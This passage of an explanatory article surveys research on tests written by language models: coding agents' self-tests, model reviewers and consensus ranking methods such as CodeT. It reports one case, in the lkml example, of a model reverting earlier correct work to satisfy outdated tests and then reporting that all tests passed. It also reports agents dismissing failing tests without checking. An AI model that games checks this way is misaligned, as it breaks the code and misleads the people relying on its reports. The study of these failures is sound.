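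Such tests can accumulate. Charoosaei and colleagues ran a simulation that combined faults from many pull requests, and the projects' own test suites detected only 14% to 30% of the faults. They designed the simulation as a severe stress test, so the figures do not show how many faults would build up in practice.

### What the code is useful for

Showing a tester the code can help it write tests that compile and choose inputs that trigger defects. The code shows which function to call and what kinds of arguments it takes, and it reveals special cases that a description may omit. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found that 87% of defects were undetectable because the generated tests did not compile. When the tests did compile, three-quarters of the missed defects went undetected because no test used an input that triggered them.

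In the Java experiment, giving GPT-4o-mini the whole class as well as the method raised the share of its assertions that compiled from 87% to 94%, and the share that passed from 65% to 77%. Huang and colleagues found that adding correct code to the description raised detection by nine points.

Both gains came from correct code, but a tester looking for faults does not know whether the code is correct. The 77% of assertions that passed were right only because the program was correct. With a faulty program, the same skill at predicting output would produce tests that the program passes despite the fault.

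Seeing the code does not consistently help, even when the code is correct. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had three models write tests from either correct HumanEval code or its description. The tests contained 151 errors in all, mostly failed assertions. GPT-4o made more errors when it worked from the code (10% of the total, against 6% from the description), while Amazon Q made fewer (19% against 28%).

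Newer models also have less need to see the code to write tests that run. In the 2026 experiment, tests written from the description alone covered at least 95% of lines for every model. But the tasks were mostly small, self-contained functions. In a large project, a description may not mention the classes, settings and test data that a working test requires, so hiding all the code could again lead to tests that don't run.

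A tester can have much of this information without seeing the part that may be wrong. The names and types of a function's arguments show how to call it without revealing the `>` in the cancellation function. A team can also let a model read the code to choose inputs, then ask for the expected results in a fresh conversation that contains only those inputs and the specification. The September 2026 study repaired its assertions in much this way, but it found the inputs that mattered by using the reference implementation, which a team checking new code would not have. Such a team could instead ask for expected results for every input and have a person look at those that disagree with the program.

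## What coding agents' own tests say about their work

Most of the experiments so far used single functions, but a coding agent works on a whole project. It receives a request and a copy of the code, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and revises its edits until it decides to submit. The tests it writes or chooses to check its own change are its *self-tests*. A failing self-test may prompt the agent to revise the code, and a passing one is usually its reason to stop.

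### The decision to stop

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied that last step in about 6,000 recorded runs of eight openly available models on SWE-bench Verified. They recovered the agent's patch (its set of edits) after each command and ran the hidden tests on it to see whether the agent would have passed if it had stopped there. They counted a self-test as passed if the agent ran the project's tests on edited code and the output showed passes and no failures.

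Agents keep working after their tests first pass. Qwen3.6-27B, the main model in the study, ran 18 more commands, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and clean up. In one agent program, mini-SWE-agent, this work accounted for 42% of the cost of the run, yet in 80–87% of cases the model submitted the patch it already had, including any errors in it.

The researchers then tried a rule that stops the agent once the same patch has passed twice. In a repeat experiment it saved 23% of the cost and solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks, though the data could not rule out a loss of more than two points. Three factors determine the loss:

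loss = share of runs stopped × share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch × net share of those changes that repair it

Stopping SWE-agent, a second agent program, once a self-test passed lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points, because the model would have changed its patch in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Some patches therefore passed the self-tests but failed the hidden tests until the agent later repaired them. The 2.8-point loss does not include patches that stayed wrong to the end. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped.

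### How much a passing self-test is worth

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared agents' final self-tests with hidden tests. They took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects in four programming languages and divided each into two to ten stages. At each stage, the agent received a specification of the new behaviour, including the names and error messages to use, and extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent never learned the outcome. Ten agents worked through all 263 stages.

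The agents ended 74% of the stages on a passing self-test.

| | Share of all stages that passed the hidden tests | Share of stages ending on a passing self-test that did |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

These figures imply that agents ended on a passing self-test in about 77% of the stages they got right and 70% of those they got wrong. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the work is right by only 1.1. The outcome of the previous stage is a far better predictor, but the agent doesn't have access to that outcome.

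Differences in difficulty between stages might distort this comparison, so Wang and colleagues also looked at 161 cases in which some agents ended a stage on a passing self-test and others ended the same stage on a failing one. On average, 52.9% of the first group and 47.9% of the second passed the hidden tests.

The success rate is low after a failed stage mainly because the new code inherits the earlier error. The agent's own tests rarely exposed that error. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed anything was wrong. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them.

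Agents also gave little weight to failing tests. They ended 367 stages on a failing self-test, and in 321 of these they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing problem. They had checked this only 23 times by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

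Testing may still have helped the agents as they worked, even though the final test results are weak evidence that the code is correct. Agents repair many of the faults their tests find, so the faults that remain are mostly ones the tests miss. Measuring how much testing helped would require a comparison with agents that cannot run tests.

#### Tests of every requirement

Among agents at the same stage, 50.4% of those that tested every criterion in the specification passed the hidden tests, compared with 38.5% of those that tested only some. This 12-point gap is larger than the gap between agents that passed their own tests and agents that failed them. Three language models read the records of each run and judged whether the agent's checks covered all, some or none of the criteria. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample.

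But in 239 stages the agent started from code that had passed so far, tested every criterion, saw its tests pass and still produced wrong code. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or incomplete implementation in another 24.3%. The boundary test for cancellations is an example of misreading, because it exercises the 24-hour criterion but expects the wrong fee.

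The 54.4% shows that a list of tested requirements is weak evidence that the tests expect the right results. It does not measure shared misreadings, because the category also includes ordinary logic mistakes, and a test can cover a criterion without using an input that triggers the fault.

In 228 of the 1,304 failed stages, the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong parameters. Three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. An agent's own tests are unlikely to reveal such mistakes because they call each function by the name the agent gave it.

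### Twenty requests in a row

To test longer sequences, Cuadron and Gupta strung the requests in their benchmark into 280 chains of 20. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent finds its earlier code in the project but has no memory of writing it. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests for the original project and the 20 requests. The ten models completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

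Small error rates at each request account for much of this. In a chain with no failures so far, most models had a 3% to 6% chance of failing at the next request. At 4.5%, only 40% of chains would get through all 20 requests without a failure (0.955²⁰), which is close to the actual average. Agents later repaired some of the other chains, by chance or while doing other work, which brings the total to 51%.

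An undetected failure also makes the next request harder. Three models failed between 22% and 29% of the requests that came right after an undetected failure, but between 6% and 14% of the same requests when they worked from the human developers' code. If hidden tests had confirmed the earlier work, models did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', so the problem was not that agents write code that is hard to build on.

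#### What agents did before submitting

Agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, about 61% of all submissions must have too, which puts the failure rate for the rest at about 9.1%. The failure rate was therefore less than one percentage point lower after a passing run than without one.

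Agents may test more when a request is hard, which would hide some of the benefit of testing. In a closer look at 300 failed and 300 successful submissions by five models, agents had written a new test before 22% of the failures and 10% of the successes, which is consistent with this explanation. The last test run had passed before 78% of the failures and 73% of the successes, a difference that could be due to chance. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, a test that was also among the hidden tests was still failing when it last appeared in the agent's own output.

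The tests in the project missed many failures. In 44% of the chains with a failure, the first failure broke behaviour that had worked before, usually a feature the agent had built for an earlier request. The tests for that feature were hidden, so the agent could not run them. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent run the developers' tests for earlier requests, and the success rates of two models on the next request rose by four to five percentage points.

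This may make agents look worse than they would in a project that adds tests with every feature. Cuadron and Gupta also instructed the agents not to modify tests, which contributed to one of the failures they describe. Claude Fable 5 was working on lkml, a Python library that reads and writes a data format. The model had correctly implemented an early request for output in which a name is followed by a space and a brace, but two of the project's old tests still required a colon after the name.

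Two requests later, in a new conversation, the model was asked to add an unrelated function. It ran the project's tests, saw the two old ones fail, and confirmed that they had failed before its change, which is more checking than most agents in Wang and colleagues' study did. Then it added the colon "so all tests pass" and reported that all 87 tests passed. The new function was correct, but the model had undone earlier correct work to satisfy outdated tests. The other nine models left the old code alone and passed.

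### When agents write tests, and what the tests run

Writing a test before the fix lets an agent check that the test detects the fault. In a *red-first check*, the agent runs the new test on the unchanged code to confirm that it fails, then makes the fix and sees the test pass. If the agent writes the test after the fix, the test may pass for reasons unrelated to the fix. The agent also has the new code in view, which can lead a model to copy the code's errors, as the previous section showed.

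*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) traced the edits in 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, 81.5% of the patches changed a test file. Agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, though the published totals imply that they wrote about 40% of the surviving blocks of test code before it. Few runs recorded a test that first failed and then passed.

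A red-first check can also miss a wrong fix, because it only shows that the test is consistent with the fix. An agent that misreads a bug report can write a test that fails on the old code and passes after the wrong fix.

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small faults in finished patches written by coding agents. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's hidden tests. The result shows that the agents' tests would catch many later regressions, but it doesn't measure how often they would have caught the agents' own mistakes, because every patch in the study had already passed the hidden tests.

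#### Tests that replace the code they should check

In larger projects, tests often use *mocks*, stand-ins that replace part of the program and return fixed answers. They are useful for a payment service, for example, since a test should not charge a real card. But a mock can also replace the code that the test should check. Suppose a function called `cancel` works out the fee with `cancellation_fee` and puts it on a receipt:

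```python
def test_cancel_exactly_24_hours():
    with patch("bookings.cancellation_fee", return_value=0):
        receipt = cancel(booking, start - timedelta(hours=24))
    assert receipt.charge == 0
```

The input and the expected result are both right, but the test still passes on the faulty program because `patch` replaces the faulty function with one that always returns zero. The test checks only that `cancel` copies a number onto a receipt. It neither triggers nor detects the fault, although its input would trigger the fault if the real function ran. A reader who checks only the inputs and assertions of generated tests will not notice that the faulty function was replaced.

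Mocks can also hide a mistake in how parts of a program connect. About 7% of the failures that Cuadron and Gupta classified were integration errors, in which the new code worked but the rest of the program never reached it. A test still passes if it calls the new code directly or mocks the missing connection. Only a test that starts where a user would can reveal the error.

### Asking another model for a verdict

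If agents can't judge their own work, another model might be able to. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models carry out 21,800 reviews in total. Each model whose code was reviewed contributed 109 pairs of implementations, with one correct and one wrong implementation of the same request in each pair. The reviewer saw one implementation at a time, could write and run tests, and had to accept the implementation, reject it or abstain.

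| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

Most models accepted nearly every implementation. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected correct implementations about as often as wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, rejecting 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. Random guessing would give a difference of zero between those two rates, compared with 15 percentage points here.

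GPT-6 Astra's verdicts seem to depend more on the request than on the code. It accepted the correct implementation and rejected the wrong one in 9% of pairs, compared with the roughly 25% expected if its verdicts on the two were unrelated. It did the reverse in about 7% of pairs and gave both implementations the same verdict in the rest.

Having reviewers write tests did not solve the problem. Their tests ran and exercised the code in at least 94% of reviews, but even the best reviewer's tests failed on the wrong implementation and passed on the correct one in only 13% of pairs.

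The review task was hard. The agents that wrote the code had submitted every wrong implementation as finished, usually after testing it, so the faults had already escaped a model's checks. Some implementations counted as wrong because they broke an earlier feature, which a reviewer may have no way to know about from the current request. A reviewer would probably catch more faults in first drafts, but a second model would normally be asked to review an agent's submitted work.

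### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a reliable verdict would help. Whenever the agent's code failed hidden tests after a request, they told the agent only that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of newly failing tests passed again after the next request without the message, and 28% to 60% did with it.

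With the repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because each repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to work out the code again.

Telling the agent which tests had failed helped far more than telling it only that something had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 45% of its failed requests in one round with the test names, and 17% without them. Repeating the message without the names up to four times raised the 17% to 29%. The agent evidently could not find many of its errors even when told they were there.

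The message came from the hidden tests, so it was almost always right, and few real reviewers could be as accurate. To test how much this matters, Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms for two models in a version of the experiment with one continuous conversation per chain. Completion fell by at most two points when a tenth of correct submissions also received the message, but by 11 to 13 points when half did, which removed most of the benefit. A person who tries the feature and reports that it doesn't work can therefore be useful even if they are sometimes wrong. The reviewers in the table would be a poor substitute, since the lenient ones would miss most errors and the strict ones would raise false alarms about half the time.

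### Faults in the hidden tests

All these results depend on the hidden tests being correct. If a hidden test is too strict, it can reject correct code, which makes the agent's passing self-test look misleading even though it was right.

Wang and colleagues checked for hidden tests that required unspecified behaviour both before and after their experiment. Beforehand, they ran 100 candidate tasks and excluded seven for defects, five of them because the hidden tests for the whole feature required such behaviour. Afterwards, one of them examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 stages, a specification explicitly stated the result that the first failing hidden test required. That result followed from the specifications in 12 stages and from the existing code in the remaining 14.

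Although the hidden tests were at fault in none of the 60 misleading passes sampled, their true share of the blame could still be as high as about 5%. At 5%, the share of passing self-tests that were right would rise from 52.7% to 55%. The 14 cases that depended on the existing code are more debatable, because an agent could have found the answer in the project but a tester working from the specification alone could not.

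Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests are less certain to be valid. Language models wrote the specifications from the tests and the developers' notes, and three models had to agree that each specification was sufficient, but no human has reviewed them. After the first runs, the researchers removed 14 chains because, in each, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed it when it built on the developers' code. These tests depended on details of the developers' solution that no specification mentioned.

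In the remaining runs, a model judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to the hidden tests. This count comes from a stricter second review, added because the first judge had flagged the tests in about a third of all failures. Other attempts had passed the tests for nearly all the suspect requests, so the tests were possible to pass. They may still have been unfair, because an agent can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same unstated choice as the developers.

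Removing those 795 failures would not make self-tests much more informative. If they were spread evenly, the failure rate would be 6.9% after a passing run and 7.6% otherwise. Even if all of them had followed a passing run, the rates would be 6.0% and 9.1%. The reviewers' results would not improve much either. If a sixth of the implementations counted as wrong were correct, Claude Opus 5.5's margin over guessing would grow from 15 points to 18.

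Chain completion is more sensitive to unfair tests, because one unfair test can make a whole chain fail. On 19 of the 280 chains, no model succeeded in any of its eight attempts. If all 19 were impossible, leaving them out would raise average completion from 51% to 55%. Unfair tests that agents sometimes pass by luck could lower completion further, but nobody has measured by how much.

The results on stopping come from SWE-bench Verified, which has a higher known rate of faults. Cuadron and Gupta point out that OpenAI's audit implies that more than 16% of the whole set is defective, so some of the patches that Yang and colleagues counted as failures may have been correct.

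Hidden tests can also be too weak to catch faulty patches, which makes agents look better than they are. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the hidden tests missed 23% of the planted faults, and the agents' own tests caught almost a quarter of the missed faults.

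## How consensus ranking picks a program

A coding agent's own tests are weak evidence that a finished program is correct. They can be more useful for comparing several programs, because the aim is only to find the one that does best. Language models can write many candidates. In 2022, one version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, solved 33.5% of the short Python problems in HumanEval when it wrote one program per problem. When it wrote 100 per problem, at least one was correct for 77.4% of the problems. The extra programs help only if there is a way to pick a correct one, and users rarely have trusted tests for that.

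*Consensus ranking* picks a program using agreement among programs and generated tests as a substitute for knowing which program is correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *CodeT*, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

### CodeT step by step

CodeT uses one language model for both the programs and the tests:

1. The model writes many programs for the same description (100 per problem for HumanEval), with a high randomness setting so that they differ.
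2. The model writes tests. Its prompt contains the description, the function's name with an empty body, and the word `assert`, which the model completes with an input and an expected result. No candidate program is in view, so code and tests come from separate contexts. The strongest Codex model produced about 390 tests per problem.
3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The group and the tests it passes are a *consensus set*.
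5. Each consensus set's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass.
6. CodeT returns any program from the set with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the scoring with three programs and five tests for the task "return the square of a number". If two programs square the number correctly, as `x * x` and `x ** 2`, and the third doubles it by mistake, the following tests would produce the paper's pattern of passes.

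| Test | `x * x` | `x ** 2` | `2 * x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | passes | passes | fails |
| 2 gives 4 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0 gives 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1 gives 2 | fails | fails | passes |
| 3 gives 6 | fails | fails | passes |

The two squaring programs pass three tests each, so their set scores 2 × 3 = 6. The doubling program passes four tests, two of which contain the same mistake it does, and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore returns a squaring program, though the doubling program would win if only the number of tests passed counted.

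In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered the number of tests passed better evidence than the number of programs that behave alike. The scores in the example become 4.2 and 4. The square root can change which set ranks first, as it did for a HumanEval problem that asks for a function to remove vowels from a text. A set of 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and a set of 41 programs that did not handle capital letters passed 147. The plain product ranks the faulty set first, 6,027 to 5,270, but with the square root the correct set wins narrowly, 947 to 941.

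### Why tests written by the model can still help

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which only 30 are right. The other 70 fail in different ways, and at most ten of them behave alike. The model also writes 400 tests, of which 160 have wrong expected results. The right programs pass the 240 correct tests, so their set scores 30 × 240 = 7,200. The ten wrong programs that behave alike might pass 200 correct tests whose inputs don't trigger their fault, plus 15 incorrect tests that contain the same mistake. Their set scores 10 × 215 = 2,150.

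CodeT therefore finds a right program even though 70% of the programs and 40% of the tests are wrong. It works without any information about which tests are right, because correct programs pass all the correct tests, while the wrong programs and tests are wrong in different ways.

CodeT improves on a single sample by drawing hundreds and selecting the behaviour that the model's programs and tests support most strongly. The extra samples add no information about what the user wanted, so if a shared misreading has the most support, CodeT selects it.

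Chen and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, given the problem. Separate contexts largely ensure this, but a model that misreads a phrase 60% of the time will still misread it in most of its programs and most of its tests. The second assumption, that wrong programs are diverse and rarely agree by chance, excludes such shared misreadings, but it does not always hold. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 18 of 48 programs apparently shared one fault.

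### What CodeT gained in 2022 and gains now

Chen and colleagues tested five models. These are the results for the strongest, code-davinci-002, judged by hidden tests.

| Problems | One program | CodeT's choice | At least one right program |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
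| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

APPS and CodeContests consist largely of problems from programming websites. The last column shows the highest score any selection method could reach with 100 programs per problem for HumanEval and MBPP, 50 for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests. CodeT closed about two-fifths of the gap to that limit on HumanEval but only about a tenth on CodeContests.

Both kinds of agreement contributed. On HumanEval, ranking the sets only by their number of programs solved 55.9% of problems, and ranking only by tests passed solved 58.4%. For the two weaker Codex models, counting tests alone was worse than taking a single program (29.9% against 33.5% for one of them). The quality of the tests also mattered. With CodeT, InCoder, a weaker model from outside OpenAI, solved 34.4% of MBPP problems using its own tests and 50.3% using tests written by code-davinci-002.

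Chen and colleagues had removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions because a model could copy them into its tests. With the examples left in, CodeT's score on HumanEval rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the hard problems in CodeContests, one trusted test, an example supplied with the problem, was more useful than many generated ones. A much simpler method than CodeT discarded every program that failed this example and picked from the rest. It solved 9.9% of the problems, compared with 3.2% for CodeT alone. Adding CodeT after the filter lowered the figure slightly, to 9.6%.

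CodeT still helps with more recent models. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested it on 58 combinations of model and benchmark, using small or compressed models that can run on a personal computer. The median gain over a single program was 7.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the gains lay between 3.3 and 11.4 points.

Galanti and colleagues also measured where selection fails, using 500 programs per task. On 57% of the tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, none of the 500 programs was right. In other cases, a right program exists but passes and fails the same generated tests as a wrong one. This led to a loss of 5.4 to 18.6 points, depending on the benchmark. CodeT can also score the wrong set of programs higher even when the tests tell the programs apart, which lowered the result by another 4.3 to 7.7 points.

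Suppose 60 of 100 programs for the cancellation rule correctly use `>=` and 40 use `>`. If no test cancels exactly 24 hours ahead, all 100 may fall into one consensus set, and a random choice from it is wrong 40% of the time. A better scoring rule could not help, because the test results don't reflect the difference between the two operators.

### Agreement on outputs

Some methods use generated inputs without expected results. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, used a separately trained model to generate test inputs. It ran the candidate programs on these inputs, grouped programs that returned the same outputs (*output clustering*), and chose from the largest groups.

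Chen and colleagues built their own version, using the inputs from CodeT's tests. It solved 55.1% of HumanEval problems with code-davinci-002, better than a single program but worse than CodeT's 65.8%. They attribute the gap to trivial programs that return the same thing for every input, such as zero or an empty string. These programs form a large cluster, but CodeT gives them a low score because they pass few tests.

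A stricter problem with clustering is that one odd output separates two programs completely. *Minimum Bayes risk* selection gives partial credit instead. The term comes from statistics and means choosing the answer with the lowest expected error. Here the other candidates stand in for the unknown right answer. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) introduced a version that runs the programs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the score of program i is

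S(i) = Σ (over other programs j) Σ (over inputs k) [output of i on k = output of j on k]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct outputs for four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model has written five programs.

| Program | Outputs | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 7 |
| C | 1, 2, 0, 4 | 7 |
| D | 7, 8, 3, 4 | 8 |
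| E | 7, 8, 3, 4 | 8 |

Clustering picks D or E because they form the only group with more than one member. The agreement score picks A, the only correct program, because B and C each match its output on three inputs.

With 64 programs per problem, this score raised the LiveCodeBench success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, so the model did not have to find inputs that separate right from wrong programs.

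They also tested GenCluster, a recent form of output clustering in which a language model compares the clusters in a tournament. It raised the success rate of a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 37.7% to 52.7%. The agreement score did about as well without the extra model calls that the tournament needs.

Whether agreement among programs beats CodeT depends on what the tests add. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write ten programs and ten test suites for each of 143 quantum programming tasks. A random program was right 42.0% of the time. Selecting programs by how much they agreed in passing and failing tests raised this to 47–48%, and CodeT raised it to 51.3%. But on hard BigCodeBench tasks, CodeT was barely better than a random choice for the same model (37.3% against 37.2%).

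#### The choice of inputs

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) compared output clustering, minimum Bayes risk selection and a weighted vote using three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models. They found no statistically significant difference between clustering and either of the other two in any of 18 settings. The inputs mattered much more. The table shows how output clustering performed on HumanEval+ with the same pool of Gemini 3 Flash programs.

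| Source of the inputs | Right program chosen |
|---|---|
| The model lists kinds of input, then gives instances of each | 97.2% |
| The model writes inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random generation | 89.4% |
| Examples in the problem description | 86.6% |

For the cancellation rule, listing kinds of input first would mean writing down "exactly at the limit" as a category before choosing any dates.

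But clustering had almost no room to improve results on easy tasks. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more hidden tests, the Gemini models' first valid program was already right more than 90% of the time, and clustering changed that figure by between −1.9 and +0.6 percentage points.

How a method treats crashes can matter far more than how it counts votes. Jiang and colleagues also tried a vote that excluded any program raising an error on a generated input. It chose a correct program only 39% to 77% of the time, far worse than taking the first valid program. A correct program may reasonably raise an error when a generated input falls outside what the specification allows, such as text where the function requires a number.

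### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Two programs that agree on fifty inputs may differ on another. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, therefore search for an input on which two programs behave differently, instead of relying on a fixed list. They use *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path. An automatic solver then looks for such an input.

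The method first discards programs that fail the examples in the problem description. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing group, starting with the largest. If the solver finds no difference within 15 seconds, the program joins that group. If every comparison reveals a difference, the program starts a new group. The method returns the representative of the largest group.

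In one contest problem, the programs had to find the largest product of a non-empty selection of numbers between −9 and 9. All ten candidates passed the examples. The solver then found the list 0, 0, −1, for which one program returned the right answer, 0, and another returned 1. The search ended with four groups of programs, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct. If one cancellation function used `>` and another used `>=`, the same kind of search would look for the one case in which they differ, a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead.

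Cho and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each writing ten programs per problem. The table averages their results.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One random program | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic grouping without the example filter | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Symbolic grouping with the example filter | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| At least one right program | 87.3% | 70.4% |

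The full method beats CodeT by three to four points, but the lead disappears without the filter that uses trusted examples. CodeT had no such filter in this comparison, so the advantage seems to come from those examples rather than the symbolic search. The search matches CodeT without generated tests, so the model doesn't have to spend time writing them. But two programs may still differ even if the search finds no difference in 15 seconds, and the available tools handle only some kinds of code.

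### Voting on the expected result

CodeT uses the expected results the model writes without changing them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, try to make those results more accurate before using them to choose a program. Their method, DuET, gets answers for each test input in two ways. The model writes several programs, and a computer runs them. The model also writes several solutions in pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps, and works through each one in text to predict the output. The most common answer becomes the expected result, and the answers from either source get extra weight if they all agree.

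Running the code and simulating the pseudocode fail for different reasons. The code may contain a mistake that the pseudocode does not, while the model may lose its place in a long calculation when it simulates the pseudocode. In one comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, when the generated code was correct, running it always gave the right output, while simulating the pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When the code was faulty, running it gave the right output 39.4% of the time and simulating the pseudocode did so 53.9% of the time.

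GPT-4 Turbo reached 74.2% accuracy by voting over direct answers on 442 LiveCodeBench problems that ask for the output for a given input. Voting over the outputs of generated programs reached 75.5%, and DuET reached 81.1%.

Han and colleagues then used the predicted results to choose among 20 programs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on easy LiveCodeBench problems.

| Source of the expected results | Right program chosen |
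|---|---|
| No selection | 33.9% |
| Running generated programs | 48.6% |
| The model's direct answers (CodeT) | 54.2% |
| Simulating pseudocode | 55.9% |
| DuET | 57.4% |

Running generated programs is a good way to predict outputs, yet here it produced the worst tests. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the expected results came from the same kind of programs that the tests were used to rank. If most programs are wrong, most of the expected results are wrong too, so the tests rank programs with the same errors higher. Selection adds little if most programs are right. Simulated pseudocode is less closely related to the candidate programs, although the same model produces it.

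The gains were smaller on harder problems. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on hard BigCodeBench tasks, a program chosen without tests was correct 24.0% of the time. CodeT lowered this to 22.6%, and DuET raised it to 25.3%.

### Using the agreement to filter tests

A consensus set contains tests as well as programs, so the same ranking can help decide which tests to keep. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ConVerTest. The model first writes test outlines, each with an input but no expected result. It completes each outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most frequent version. Separately, the model writes candidate programs, asks itself questions about possible mistakes in each one and revises it. ConVerTest then uses CodeT's score, with the square root, to select the best program and discards every test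 that this program fails.

Taherkhani and colleagues called a test valid if the benchmark's reference program passed it. On hard BigCodeBench tasks, filtering raised the share of valid tests from 72% to 86% for GPT-5 mini and from 51% to 90% for a small Gemma model. Across three models and two benchmarks, the filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and the share of small planted faults that the suites caught fell by at most two percentage points. *ACES* (2026) instead separates informative tests from misleading ones using only the record of which programs pass which tests.

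Tests filtered in this way may help check other programs but, like regression tests, they cannot reveal a fault in the program used to select them. Between 9% and 16% of the tests that ConVerTest's filter kept were still invalid. Each of these tests expected behaviour that the chosen program showed but the reference program did not.

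## When consensus ranking selects a shared error

Consensus ranking can do worse than a random choice when a model makes the same mistake in most of its programs. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the cancellation rule. Six use `>` and wrongly charge a customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead, and four correctly use `>=`. The model also writes twenty tests. Fourteen don't cover a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead, so every program passes them. The other six do, and five of those expect the wrong fee.

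The six wrong programs pass 19 tests and score 6 × 19 = 114. The four right ones pass 15 and score 60, so CodeT returns a wrong program. The table shows what happens if the model makes fewer mistakes.

| Programs that misread the rule | Boundary tests that misread it | Score of the wrong group | Score of the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 6 × 19 = 114 | 4 × 15 = 60 |
| 6 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 6 × 15 = 90 | 4 × 19 = 76 |
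| 6 of 10 | none | 6 × 14 = 84 | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 5 × 15 = 75 | 5 × 19 = 95 |

With six wrong programs, the wrong group wins even if every boundary test is correct. The fourteen tests that every program passes provide no information about the boundary, but each adds six points to the wrong group's score and only four to the right group's. Without them, the right group would win the second case by 20 to 6.

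Errors in the code and errors in the tests therefore affect the score separately, and better tests may not make up for a majority of wrong programs. In practice, CodeT uses the square root of the number of programs, which reduces this problem. The group of correct programs then scores higher in the second case, 38 to 36.7, but still scores lower in the first, 30 to 46.5.

Generating more programs makes a wrong choice more likely if most of them misread the rule in the same way. Suppose each program has a 60% chance of using the wrong reading, and the boundary tests are split evenly between the two readings, so the larger group of programs wins. With ten programs, the wrong group is larger 63% of the time. With 100 programs, it is larger 97% of the time, although a program picked at random would be wrong only 60% of the time. If each program had a 40% chance of using the wrong reading, generating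 more programs would make the right choice almost certain.

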